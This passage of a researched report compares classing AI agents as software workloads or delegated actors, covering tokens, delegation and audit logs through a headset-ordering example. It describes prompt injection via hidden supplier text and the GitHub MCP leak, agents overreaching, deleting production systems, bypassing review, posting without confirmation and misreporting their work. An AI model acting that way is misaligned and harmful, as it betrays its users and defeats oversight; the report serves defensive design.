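The ordering system could now reject an order for 500 headsets, or for 80, without having to detect prompt injection. But each service has to define its own fields and write the code that enforces them, and a supplier's shop may not be able to interpret the employer's fields. Fisher and Galluzzo also warn that moving from API keys to modern tokens does not by itself narrow access, because many companies still grant broad permissions by job role.

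Another failure occurs when software passes a token along unchanged. The purchasing AI agent might send its token to a price-comparison tool, which might forward the same token to the catalogue. The token would identify Dana and the purchasing AI agent to the catalogue, but it wouldn't identify the tool. The tool would also hold a token that allows orders. Kasselman and colleagues call this an antipattern because it makes stolen credentials more likely and helps an attacker move from one system to another. They recommend that the tool exchange the token for a new one meant only for the catalogue. Every developer in the chain has to implement this exchange, and forwarding the original token causes no problem until someone abuses it.

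Delegation is hardest to record where a service accepts only a username and password. Kasselman and colleagues allow an AI agent to trade its workload credential for another that suits an older system. But if that system has only ordinary user accounts, the agent must log in as Dana or through a shared account. The company could place a gateway in front of the system to check the delegated token and then log in with a password that the agent never sees. The gateway would have a full record of the delegation, but the older system's log would show only the account.

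People also create this problem for themselves. According to Fisher and Galluzzo, it has quickly become common for people to give AI agents their personal and company passwords, or to run agents on their own computers under their own accounts. In both cases, the agent has the person's own permissions. The OpenID Foundation's (2026) response to NIST describes a similar gap between the fine-grained results that people expect from identity systems and what companies have deployed.

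### Transaction tokens

Once the order arrives, it may pass through separate internal services for stock, budget and payment. If each service hands the access token to the next, an attacker who finds the token in a log could use it to start a new order with a larger amount. A transaction token reduces this risk. The procurement service exchanges the access token for a record tied to one transaction, which includes:

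- Dana's identity and what she authorised
- details of the caller, such as its network address
- details of the transaction, such as the amount
- a unique transaction number

The internal services pass this record along instead. According to Kasselman and colleagues, nobody can use it as an access token or reuse it for another order or for the same order with a different amount. It also expires quickly. A service that needs to call an outside system may be able to exchange the transaction token for a new access token.

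A transaction token starts protecting an order only when the order reaches the company's procurement service. If hidden text has already led the purchasing AI agent to request 500 headsets, the token will contain the 30,000 euro total and protect it from tampering until payment. The system needs a separate rule to compare the order with what Dana wanted.

### From a mission to permissions

Kasselman and colleagues call a request like Dana's to her purchasing AI agent a "mission". A mission can also come from a system or another agent. Before the agent requests any access, someone or something has to work out which services the mission requires and turn Dana's words into structured fields like those shown above. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen in a planning step, but their draft doesn't cover the method.

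This is the least developed part of the design, and the task's permissions in the intersection rule depend on it. If a language model does the translation, it may misread the request or leave out the limit. But if the model plans before it opens any supplier's page, it cannot yet have read the hidden text, so the limits it requests will reflect Dana's words, not the attacker's. The model cannot change those limits once the server has put them in the token.

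The approach suits a task that Dana can describe fully in advance. It works less well for "equip the new office", where the AI agent discovers what it needs along the way. Booth and colleagues ask how to set the least necessary privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. An agent could ask Dana for more authority partway through, but under the draft the authorization server has to record her approval as a new grant, so a click on "approve" in a chat window is not enough.

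### What a supplier needs to know about Dana

The order eventually has to go to an outside supplier, and a supplier with its own authorization server will not accept tokens from the employer's server. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the AI agent first exchange its current token for a signed grant addressed to the supplier's server, then present the grant there to get a token for the supplier's shop. If all the servers trust the same identity provider, as is often the case for the online services one company uses, a simpler version of this exchange saves Dana a second login. Both versions require the supplier's server to trust what the employer's side has signed.

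The supplier may not need Dana's name. Flanagan argues that a service can confirm that an AI agent has authority without learning who granted it. If a shop only wants to know whether it will be paid, the employer's backing for the order might be enough.

Flanagan is more worried about people who use AI agents in their private lives. Someone might ask an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline normally sees only that somebody looked at flights on its website. If systems pass along the person's intent and a stable identifier, several companies could combine their records and infer details such as the medical condition and the job interview. Flanagan compares this with tracking people across websites, which engineers have spent years trying to limit.

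Kasselman and colleagues address part of the problem. They require systems to keep a user's identity from unrelated services, and to disclose across organisations only what the access decision needs. They also prefer unreadable tokens when the contents are sensitive. A company can follow this advice and still keep a full record of the delegation on its own authorization server. An outside investigator would then need the company's cooperation to connect the order to Dana.

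### How the main proposals differ

Other proposals also separate the person from the AI agent, but they differ in what they call the agent and what they require of the people behind it.

The OAuth extension *On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents* (Senarath and Dissanayaka of WSO2, 2025) treats the AI agent as an actor distinct from the client application that hosts it. The application names the agent in its request for the user's approval, so Dana would see which agent she was authorising. The application later presents a token that authenticates the agent, and the server records the agent in the `act` claim from the first hop. The record therefore identifies the agent even when a chat application hosts many agents under one client identifier. Kasselman and colleagues' approach uses the standard fields and is enough when the agent and the client are the same.

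Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, bases a separate protocol, AAuth, on the agent's identity. Each AI agent has its own cryptographic identity and signs its requests, so it does not need to register with every service beforehand. A service can admit the agent based on that identity or require authorisation from a person.

In a 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation, South urges companies to replace impersonation with explicit delegation, in which the AI agent proves its authority but remains distinguishable from the user. South also says that authority should narrow each time one agent delegates to another. The paper describes principles and gaps but does not define a protocol.

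In Microsoft's directory product, Entra Agent ID, each AI agent has an entry called an "agent identity". Administrators assign it a sponsor, a person or group responsible for the agent's purpose and for deciding when to remove it. The agent can act for a logged-in user or run with its own permissions.

| Proposal | What it calls the AI agent | Where the person appears | Must a human stand behind it? |
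|---|---|---|---|
| Kasselman and colleagues' draft | A workload that acts as an OAuth client | In the `sub` claim, when the agent acts for a user | No. It may act for a system or on its own behalf |
| OAuth on-behalf-of extension | An actor, separate from the client application | In the `sub` claim, with the agent in `act` | Yes. A user approves the named agent |
| AAuth | An agent with its own cryptographic identity | In the authorisation, when a service requires one | Not for every request |
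| South's paper for the OpenID Foundation | An agent with delegated authority, distinct from its user | In an explicit on-behalf-of grant | Yes, when it acts for a user |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | An agent identity in the company's directory | In the token for delegated access, and as the sponsor in the directory | A sponsor for the identity, but not a user for each act |

The last column covers two kinds of human involvement. Dana approves a particular purchase, while a sponsor is responsible for the purchasing AI agent itself and may not know about the headset order. An AI agent that reorders paper every Monday can have a sponsor but no approving user, and one that a user has authorised may have nobody responsible for maintaining it. A company needs both records if it wants to know who asked for an order and who should fix the agent.

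None of the proposals makes the AI agent a legal person or requires a choice between workload and delegated actor. Even the on-behalf-of extension, which emphasizes the user most, requires the agent to authenticate, and the agent could use a workload credential to do so.

### NIST's position

NIST has so far published questions and advice about AI agents' identity, but no standard. In the February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues list "access delegation" among the project's areas of interest. They want to link specific users to AI agents so that someone remains accountable for what the agents do. They also list OAuth alongside SPIFFE, a workload identity scheme. They describe SPIFFE as one way to identify and authenticate "agent workloads". NIST thus began by considering both workload identity and delegation, but it left open how to handle authority exercised on someone's behalf.

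The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law reported that some of the replies asked for standard ways to bind an AI agent cryptographically to the human who granted its authority. Current bot-detection systems mainly block automation, but online shops will need to tell an authorised purchasing agent from a malicious one.

The NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge of the project, has since released a summary of the comments on an online resource hub and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. Fisher and Galluzzo drew on the same comments for their August post, which takes a clearer position than the concept paper. They want companies to treat AI agents as "first-class entities", each with its own entry instead of a person's. They would bind each agent to a user or system, and the option of a system allows an agent to run without a particular human behind each act.

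Fisher and Galluzzo think existing methods of delegation can handle many uses of AI agents inside companies. Consumer services are harder, since a shop has little control over the identity of a customer's agent and may mistake it for the customer. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at ways to issue agents their own authenticators and bind them to users, but Fisher and Galluzzo say this work is in its early phases. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Booth's (2026) *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* continued the series of posts in October.

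The project page switched from "AI" to "SI" because of a presidential order. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that the September order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". AI companies generally use that word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but NIST's project still covers the same kind of system. The page describes software that makes decisions and takes actions with limited human supervision, in nearly the same words as the paper.

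Booth and colleagues limit the project's initial scope to uses inside companies, where an organisation can control both its AI agents and the systems they reach. They leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. The purchasing AI agent falls within that scope while it uses its employer's procurement service, but it is an outside agent to a supplier that has never dealt with the employer.

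## What does each classification assume about an AI agent's behaviour?

Access controls are based on expectations about how the holder of the access will behave. A company that gives a payroll program a permanent connection to the salary database expects it to run the same queries every month. If the company lets Dana spend up to 5,000 euros, it expects her to notice when an order is clearly wrong, such as one for 500 headsets that nobody needs. When the company classes its purchasing AI agent as a workload or as a delegated actor, it tends to adopt the controls that go with that label, along with the expectations behind them.

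| Expectation | A control that depends on it | Does it hold for an AI agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Known code | Attestation | Mostly for the agent's own code, less for the language model it calls |
| Known place | Credentials tied to the company's own machines | Yes if the company runs the agent, often not if it rents one |
| Known job | A list of permitted connections, with an alarm for anything else | Only for narrow, repetitive tasks |
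| Judgement | Access somewhat wider than the job needs | Sometimes, but not reliably |
| Fear of consequences | Disciplinary rules and personal liability | No |
| Human speed | Weekly expense reviews | No |

The first three rows come from controls on workloads, and the last three from controls on people.

### Known code, known place, known job

*Agents Are More Like Humans Than Workloads*, a post on Ryan Hurst's blog Unmitigated Risk, compares a workload to a robot arm on an assembly line. The arm takes bolts from Bin A and puts them in Hole B. If it reaches for Bin Z, the system shuts it down, because it never has a reason to go there. An administrator can write that rule because somebody designed the whole line.

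The expectations about code and place partly hold when the workload is an AI agent. Attestation can still check both, although South points out that SPIFFE relies on knowledge and control of the infrastructure. Code is also a weaker guide to behaviour for an AI agent than for other workloads. In *Squares and Rectangles*, a post for the identity company Aembit, Zaballos notes that a model update, a changed prompt or a new tool can alter what an agent does without the security team's knowledge. The agent keeps the credential that the team approved for its earlier behaviour.

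The assumption that a workload has a known job fits AI agents least well. Under the WIMSE architecture draft, a workload has a specific purpose. "Buy 50 headsets" gives a purchasing AI agent a purpose, but it doesn't determine which suppliers' pages the agent opens, or in what order. Lombardo, who defends the workload classification, accepts that an AI agent chooses its tools through reasoning that "didn't exist when the agent was deployed".

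This makes it hard to treat deviation as an error. A payroll program that contacts an unfamiliar address has probably been compromised, while a purchasing agent that does so may have found a supplier with cheaper headsets. Zaballos writes that administrators must choose between narrow permissions, which make tasks fail or flood staff with access requests, and broad ones, which leave the agent with access it rarely needs.

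### Judgement, fear and human speed

Employers deliberately leave gaps in their controls on people. Dana's employer has no rule against buying ten headsets for each employee, because it relies on her to see that this would be absurd and to worry about having to explain it. Hurst writes that AI agents have "neither liability nor common sense", so the surrounding systems must provide restraints that people partly provide for themselves.

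An AI agent cannot be held liable in the way an employee can. An employer can revoke an AI purchasing agent's credential after a bad order, but it cannot fine or dismiss the agent, and the prospect of revocation gives software no reason to be careful. Legal duties that rely on deterrence have the same problem. Agents can, however, have more or less common sense, and researchers have begun to measure how much.

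Speed affects how well after-the-fact controls work. A weekly expense review limits the damage from a careless employee because one person can place only so many orders in a week. The coding agent at PocketOS, by contrast, deleted a database and its backups in nine seconds. NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo warn that AI agents can try many routes to a goal far faster than people, and that even an agent with strict limits may find an abandoned credential and use it to gain more access.

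Companies often respond by asking a person to approve each sensitive step. Fisher and Galluzzo expect this to produce consent fatigue, in which people approve requests by reflex to keep the work moving. They compare it to an attack in which someone sends login prompts until the victim accepts one. Approval restores human judgement only while the person keeps reading the requests.

### Hurst's case for the human model

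Hurst contrasts the robot arm with Alice, a consultant whom a chief executive hires to improve efficiency. Her badge identifies her as the chief executive's proxy. Nobody put the basement on a list of rooms she may enter, but when the problem turns out to be there, a guard checks the badge and lets her in. Company policy still limits where she can go with the badge.

Hurst thinks AI agents resemble Alice mainly because of where they work. Workload identity suits a closed environment, in which administrators know every service and connection in advance. An AI agent investigating why a company can't issue security certificates might go from public logs to a supplier's status page, then to a chat channel and a three-year-old wiki page. No one could list that route in advance without having already solved the problem.

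Permissions also take a different form. A workload has a list of permitted actions, and the system denies everything else. Alice has a goal with limits: a scope of work, no access to personnel records, approval for commitments above 50,000 dollars, and weekly check-ins. She does not automatically get access beyond her scope, but she can ask for it and explain why it is relevant.

Hurst accepts the more common argument that AI agents are unpredictable, but ranks it second to openness. If unpredictability were the main problem, more reliable models might eventually make workload controls sufficient. But in Hurst's view, even a perfectly reliable AI agent would need to reach systems that nobody had registered for it.

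His ranking is more convincing about how to grant access than about how harm occurs. The PocketOS agent didn't need an open environment to delete its own company's database, which it did with a token that the database already accepted. The contrast between open and closed environments also combines which systems an AI agent may reach with whose text it reads, although a company can control these separately. Dana's employer could restrict its agent to four registered suppliers' systems, but any of those suppliers could still put hidden text on a page.

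Hurst concedes that most current AI agents do short, concrete jobs, such as fixing a bug or resolving a support ticket, and that the workload model is "a reasonable fit" for these. He is therefore partly forecasting that the valuable work will be longer and more open-ended. At the IETF's June meeting, Justin Richer made the related point that one of the trickiest parts of such work is making it fit the cases it suits and avoid the others.

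The human model is also unfinished. According to Hurst, no deployed identity protocol fully supports goals with limits. Access systems evaluate an action on a resource, and he thinks only another language model could judge whether a request serves a goal like "fix the billing error". The same kind of software that needs governing would then do the governing. For now, he suggests that the AI agent propose each unforeseen step and that a policy or a person approve it, which brings back consent fatigue.

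### Can delegation be added to a workload?

Kalyanasundaram would fill the gaps in workload identity by combining it with tokens that carry the delegation, and Kasselman and colleagues similarly combine it with OAuth. On this view, engineers can keep the workload classification and add a layer on top to address the known-job problem.

Hurst says the missing parts (delegation, consent, limited sessions and trust that can grow during a task) all come from systems built for people. An engineer who adds them one by one may be "just rebuilding human identity with extra steps". He also points out that AAuth, Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and Google's Agent2Agent protocol all use delegation.

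Hurst's answer shows where the ideas came from, but a control can work well whatever its origin. He calls attestation a prerequisite for delegation, because nobody can safely delegate authority to software they can't verify. He would build human-style delegation on top of workload-style attestation, and Kasselman and colleagues' draft has almost the same structure. The IETF's workload identity group has adopted that draft, so his claim that every serious effort turns to human identity is too strong, though the draft takes its delegation layer from OAuth, as he would predict.

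The remaining disagreement is mostly practical. Hurst doubts that OAuth can serve AI agents that find new services as they work, because its designers assumed that applications would register in advance. Kasselman and colleagues think existing standards can cover more of this, including ways for an AI agent to discover how a tool is protected. Neither side has a finished method for turning a goal into permissions. Hurst calls this the hardest unsolved problem in the field, and Kasselman and colleagues' draft leaves it out of scope.

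### A million permitted sequences

A small calculation shows why the known-job expectation matters so much. Suppose the purchasing AI agent has permission to use ten tools, takes six steps, and can use any tool more than once. The number of possible sequences is

10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10⁶ = 1,000,000

A script that always makes the same six calls has only one possible sequence. A script with three yes-or-no branches has at most eight, so a tester can try them all. The figure of a million sequences also leaves out the details of each call, such as the supplier and the quantity.

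Per-action permissions can limit each action. If the ordering system rejects any order above 3,000 euros, it will reject the 30,000 euro order whatever the agent has read. An administrator can also remove a tool, which eliminates every sequence that includes it and leaves 9⁶, or 531,441, possible sequences.

Such permissions are much less useful when the harm comes from a combination of steps. For example, an agent may need one tool that opens its employer's confidential budget and another that sends messages to suppliers. If it writes to a supplier after opening the budget, it could reveal how much the employer is willing to pay. In 114,265 of the million sequences, the agent opens the budget at some point before it sends a message. A system that checks each request separately can prevent these only by removing one of the two tools, which would also rule out 354,294 sequences without the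 risky combination. A rule that blocks messages once the agent has opened the budget would exclude only the 114,265, but the system would have to record earlier steps. These counts are not probabilities, since an AI agent will follow some sequences far more often than others.

Repetition causes a similar problem. With a limit of 3,000 euros per order, an agent could use its six steps to place six orders for a total of 18,000 euros. The employer needs a running total as well as a limit on each order. The separate credential-handling component that Bu proposes could keep that total.

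Classing an agent as a workload or a delegated actor doesn't change the number of possible sequences if it keeps the same ten permissions. Delegation helps when it limits the agent to fewer permissions for the task. If Dana's request needs only four tools, the number of sequences falls to 4⁶, or 4,096. An operator could give a workload the same four tools, but would have to set up its permissions again for each new kind of task.

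Kasselman and colleagues recommend monitoring across systems for "unexpected action sequences". The monitoring system needs some model of what to expect to recognise such a sequence, so part of the known-job problem returns. The system may also raise the alarm only after the message has gone to the supplier.

### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how an AI agent in a real product leaked private data after reading a public bug report. The researchers used a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can file a bug report, called an issue, on a public GitHub repository, and the researchers filed one containing instructions for an AI agent. When the account's owner asked Claude Desktop, running Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues, the agent read the malicious one, fetched data from the private repositories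 and published it in a proposed code change that anyone could see. The leak included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The AI agent reached GitHub through a connector based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI agents to outside tools. Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could read the private data because it worked through the user's account. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* attributes the danger to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone tricks it into misusing its legitimate authority.

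Neither a workload credential nor a delegation record would have prevented the leak. The credential would have confirmed that the right software was running, and the record would have accurately shown that the agent was acting for a user entitled to read every one of those repositories.

A narrower permission would have worked under either classification. The owner had asked about one public repository, so a token limited to that repository would have prevented access to the private data. Kalyanasundaram argues that such single-purpose tokens would have weakened the attack even with the malicious text present. Delegation has a practical advantage because the system issues a token for each request and can use the request to set the token's limit.

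Invariant Labs, which sells security software for AI agents, also suggests restricting an agent to one repository per session. This rule restricts sequences of actions, like the one that blocks messages after the agent has opened the budget. It would have stopped the leak, but it would also stop a legitimate task that involves copying code between two repositories. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but according to Invariant Labs, many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

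The demonstration shows that the attack was possible against a leading model of 2025, but not how often it would succeed or how current models would respond.

### Overreach without an attacker

AI agents also exceed their instructions without being attacked. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an AI agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the day's stated goals. The study distinguishes action overreach, such as calling an airport when the task required no call, from data overreach, such as reading the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. Spending limits and blocks on deletion would not prevent data overreach.

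In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents stay within a user's instructions when nothing else restricts them. They collected 44 documented cases of overreach and developed them into 286 short tasks. Each task had an instruction, criteria for completion and a list of actions that the user had not authorised but the test environment deliberately left possible. They ran every task with four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent), a total of 6,864 runs.

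The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2 per cent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for one setup of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 per cent for one setup of GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In one task, the user allowed the agent to consult a forum about a programming error, and the agent posted sensitive code there from the user's account before reporting the correct fix.

Several of the results bear on whether an AI agent has the restraints that controls on people expect:

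- More reasoning made almost no difference. The rate was 19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort.
- In 91 pairs of similar tasks, the rate was 17.9 per cent when the unauthorised action would directly harm safety or privacy and 20.8 per cent when it would not. The difference was small enough to be chance.
- In 87 other pairs, ordinary pressures in the task led to overreach in 23.5 per cent of runs, compared with 17.6 per cent for malicious injected instructions.
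- Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0 per cent of runs, and the others in 21.6 per cent.

The second result measures caution, because the tasks varied the harm to other people and not any penalty for the agent. It is still the closest the study comes to testing fear of consequences. A worried employee would presumably take much more care when an action could hurt someone, but the AI agents took little or no more. The result on consultation is encouraging, although it doesn't prove that asking caused the improvement. The simulated user also answered every question and consistently refused unauthorised proposals, which a person who has already handled many requests that day may not do.

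Zhang and colleagues built their tasks around known failures, so 19.2 per cent is not an estimate of how often AI agents overreach in everyday use. The result does weaken Hurst's concession about short tasks, because the agents went beyond clear, limited requests even with a five-minute deadline. The environment removed the usual access controls, so the study cannot show how many actions each classification would have stopped. In the forum case, permission to read but not post would have prevented the leak, whereas proof of the agent's identity would not have.

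Written limits help to some extent. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents routine jobs, such as tidying a folder that also held the only backup of some production credentials. They tested 76 pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether they stated what the user had authorised. Without the statement, overreach by Claude Code rose from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent with the model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9 to 15.8 per cent with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers also varied other features of the scenarios, the effect with GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points. Clear instructions are therefore worth writing, but a company can't rely on them as it would on blocking a command.

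The software around the model had a larger effect in the main benchmark of 500 scenarios. Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7 per cent of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1 per cent in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, though its figures exclude runs that timed out. An automatic checker produced the overreach rates, and a human reviewer who examined a sample of 50 runs rejected about a quarter of the checker's findings of overreach.

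A later study, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), complicates that result. It found overreach in 19.51 per cent of 10,000 coding tasks, and attributed 56 per cent of the variation between setups to the agent framework and 21 per cent to the model. But the worst setup, at 57.2 per cent, was OpenHands with the newer model GLM-5. *SNARE*'s rates are higher than a neutral sample would give, because it runs more of the kinds of scenario that trigger overreach most often and adds pressure to the prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' study, by contrast, the averages for the three harnesses differed by less than two percentage points. The surrounding software clearly can restrain an AI agent, but these studies don't support a general ranking of products.

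### Failures inside companies

In SC Media's *Why AI agents need their own identity*, Art Poghosyan, who runs the identity company Britive, describes a December 2025 incident at Amazon. The company's coding agent, Kiro, had a minor bug to fix but instead deleted and recreated the production environment, causing 13 hours of downtime. Kiro had inherited the elevated permissions of the engineer who deployed it, and it bypassed the two-person review that a human making the same change would have faced. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls.

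Classification matters more here than in the GitHub case. While Kiro was using the engineer's permissions, the company couldn't give it less access than the engineer had. A separate workload identity or a delegated grant for the bug fix would have made that possible. Somebody would still have had to restrict the access, because a separate identity with the same elevated permissions could have deleted the same environment.

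In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta posted technical advice on an internal forum without the required confirmation. An engineer followed the advice and exposed sensitive data to unauthorised employees for nearly two hours. The agent had valid credentials, and the confirmation requirement existed only in its instructions. Under either classification, the forum's software could have held the post until someone approved it. But the exposure resulted from the engineer's actions, so the judgement that companies expect from people also failed.

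In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an analysis of why the model Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. A list of permitted network destinations, an ordinary workload control, might have contained the attack, but AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. A record of who had authorised the test would not have stopped the attack.

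Permissions also don't prevent poor work. If the purchasing AI agent compared only two suppliers but told Dana it had checked twenty, it would still be within its permissions, and neither classification would prevent the failure.

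## What can an audit establish under each classification?

Suppose nobody turned Dana's 3,000 euro limit into a rule that the ordering system enforces. On 8 December 2026, hidden text on a supplier's page leads the purchasing AI agent to order 500 headsets. The system accepts the order, and finance notices the 30,000 euro invoice in January. An auditor has to find out which software placed the order, for whom, under what permission, on what instruction, and who approved it. The auditor would probably start with the ordering system's log, where the entry depends on whether the company classed the agent as a software workload or a delegated actor.

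### Four log entries for one order

If the AI agent worked inside Dana's own session, the entry might be:

```
time        2026-12-08T10:03:12Z
user        dana
client      procurement-web-portal
permission  orders.create (role: buyer)
action      create order, 500 headsets, 30,000 EUR
decision    allowed
```

This entry is misleading about the software because it looks complete but doesn't show that an AI agent was using the portal session. No field gives the auditor a reason to look for an agent, so the investigation would probably begin with Dana.

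With a shared service account:

```
time        2026-12-08T10:03:12Z
account     svc-procurement
permission  orders.create (standing role: procurement-admin)
action      create order, 500 headsets, 30,000 EUR
decision    allowed
```

The auditor can now see that the order came through an account meant for software, but the entry contains no reference to Dana. If an invoice-matching program and a stock-control script share the account, the entry also doesn't show which of them placed the order.

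With workload identity alone:

```
time        2026-12-08T10:03:12Z
workload    spiffe://employer.example/procurement/purchasing-agent
permission  orders.create (workload rule 12)
action      create order, 500 headsets, 30,000 EUR
decision    allowed
```

This record identifies the purchasing AI agent. It would be a good record of Monday's paper order, which the agent placed without being asked. For the headsets, the auditor has to search the agent's own records to find out that Dana asked for them.

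With delegation and both identities:

```
time        2026-12-08T10:03:12Z
subject     dana
client      spiffe://employer.example/procurement/purchasing-agent
permission  orders.create
token_id    a91f-5520
action      create order, 500 headsets, 30,000 EUR
decision    allowed
```

The last entry contains a token's identifier instead of the token itself, as Kasselman and colleagues advise. The auditor can look up the identifier on the authorization server and find, for example, that Dana approved the AI agent's access at 09:58.

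| Question | Impersonation | Shared service account | Workload identity alone | Delegation with both identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which software acted? | Wrong answer: the web portal | One of several programs | The purchasing AI agent | The purchasing AI agent |
| For whom? | Dana, who appears to have acted herself | Unknown | Unknown | Dana |
| Under what permission? | Dana's own role | The account's standing role | A rule for the workload | A grant from Dana to the AI agent |
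| On what instruction? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who approved it? | Dana, apparently | Unknown | Unknown | Dana approved the access, but perhaps not this order |

The service account entry omits more than the impersonation entry, but an auditor can see what is missing and keep looking. The impersonation entry is more likely to lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion and end the inquiry early. None of the four entries contains Dana's instruction to buy 50 headsets, so even the best of them doesn't show that anything went wrong.

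### How organisations identify AI agents now

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, conducted in January 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. Respondents were asked which identities their AI agents act under and could choose more than one. Application or workload identities were the most common, at 52 per cent, followed by shared service accounts at 43 per cent, an identity of the agent's own at 36 per cent and a human user's identity at 31 per cent. Another 12 per cent were unsure. Many companies would therefore find more than one of the sample entries in their logs.

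The survey's options did not include an AI agent acting under its own name for a named user, so the results can't show how common the fourth entry is. The 36 per cent with a dedicated identity is well above the 21.9 per cent that Otsuka and colleagues cite, but the wording of the questions may explain the difference as much as any change in practice.

The Cloud Security Alliance's press release *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) emphasises a survey finding that 68 per cent of organisations can't clearly tell AI agents from humans. But that figure includes everyone who chose a weaker answer than "very clearly". In the same survey, 69 per cent agreed that they could trace an AI agent's actions back to the context or person that started them, though only 25 per cent agreed strongly. Both results are respondents' opinions of their own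 systems, and nobody checked them against logs. The identity company Aembit paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

Even a random sample of 228 would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, and Baron doesn't describe the sample as random. The answers about identity types are probably more reliable than the answers about risk, because they report facts and a vendor gains less from any particular result. The survey is reasonable evidence that shared accounts and borrowed human identities are common, but the exact percentages are too uncertain to rely on.

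A log entry does little to settle who is held responsible inside a company. When an AI agent impersonates a user, the log records the user's name. Yet only 6 per cent of organisations hold the user who started an agent responsible when it does something unintended, while 28 per cent hold security or IT teams responsible and 25 per cent hold developers responsible.

The headline result of a second Cloud Security Alliance survey from the same month, with 418 responses, was that 82 per cent of enterprises have unknown AI agents in their environments. Token Security financed the survey and helped write the questions. The company's chief executive says AI agents are "not just another workload", so the sponsor had already taken a side on classification.

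### The minimum audit fields

Kasselman and colleagues require audit logs to record at least seven kinds of information. For the delegated headset order, they might contain:

| Required information | Headset order |
|---|---|
| The AI agent's authenticated identifier | The purchasing AI agent's SPIFFE ID |
| The user or system it acts for, if any | Dana |
| The resource or tool | The ordering system |
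| The requested action and the access decision | Create an order; allowed |
| The time, and an identifier that links related records | 10:03:12 and a request number |
| Any security or risk assessment that influenced the decision | Attestation passed at 09:50 |
| Any later revocation or other remedy, and its cause | Access revoked in January after the invoice |

These fields identify the software and the person it acted for. They include the decision to allow the order, but not the grant or rule behind it. The draft separately recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain of a task, including the delegated authority. Dana's name shows whose authority the AI agent used, but if purchases above a certain amount need a manager's approval, no required field identifies the manager.

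A log that records only the action, such as "create an order", would not distinguish an order for 50 headsets from one for 500. Kalyanasundaram proposes a gateway between AI agents and their tools that would record the parameters and result of every call, including the quantity and price.

The instruction is missing, as is the reason the model chose to order 500. Booth and colleagues raised this problem in February, when they asked how AI agents could log both their actions and their intent in a way that others can verify. They also proposed tracking where prompts and other input data come from, which may be more useful because an investigator can check what a model read more easily than what it intended.

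### Why the model ordered 500

An investigator could ask the AI agent why it ordered 500 headsets. The model would generate an explanation from the text it received with the question, such as the conversation and the order. It has no separate record of the computation that produced the order. An explanation such as "The supplier offered a bulk discount" might be plausible but unrelated to the actual cause.

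Reasons that the model writes before it acts are more useful than reasons it gives afterward, because they are part of the text from which it produces its next step. They can still omit something that influenced the choice. An attacker can also use the same hidden text to falsify them, by instructing the AI agent to order 500 headsets and give "requested by Dana" as the reason. A field for the model's stated reason would then contain the attacker's false reason with a valid signature and date. Investigators should treat such a field as a lead to check against other records.

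Better evidence would come from saving everything the model received before each tool call: Dana's request, the standing instructions, and the suppliers' pages. An investigator could find the hidden text there. To test whether it caused the order, the investigator could run the same model many times on the saved input, with and without the hidden text. If the model usually ordered 500 headsets when the text was included and never when it was removed, the cause would be fairly clear, whatever explanation the model had generated. This test requires the same version of the model, which the AI provider may have withdrawn by January.

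### Non-repudiation

Non-repudiation is evidence that stops someone from falsely denying an act. The definitions in NIST's *non-repudiation* glossary entry differ. In NIST's digital signature standards, the term means that a third party can verify that data came from the holder of a particular private key. In its catalogue of security controls, it concerns whether an individual took a certain action, such as sending a message or approving information. A signature made with the purchasing AI agent's key meets the first definition, but to meet the second, the company also needs a record that connects the order to Dana.

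Open Security Architecture's *AU-10 Non-repudiation* reproduces the catalogue's control, which requires evidence that an individual "(or process acting on behalf of an individual)" performed an action. An AI agent with a delegated grant fits the description of such a process, so a company can apply the control to it without inventing a new category.

The evidence also depends on how the AI agent authenticates. With mutual TLS, the ordering system can verify the agent's identity during the connection, but afterwards its only evidence is its own log entry. If the agent signs each request, the system can keep the signature. Kasselman and colleagues describe a signing method for web requests in which the signature covers a digest of the request's content, so anyone with the agent's public key could later confirm that it signed an order for 500.

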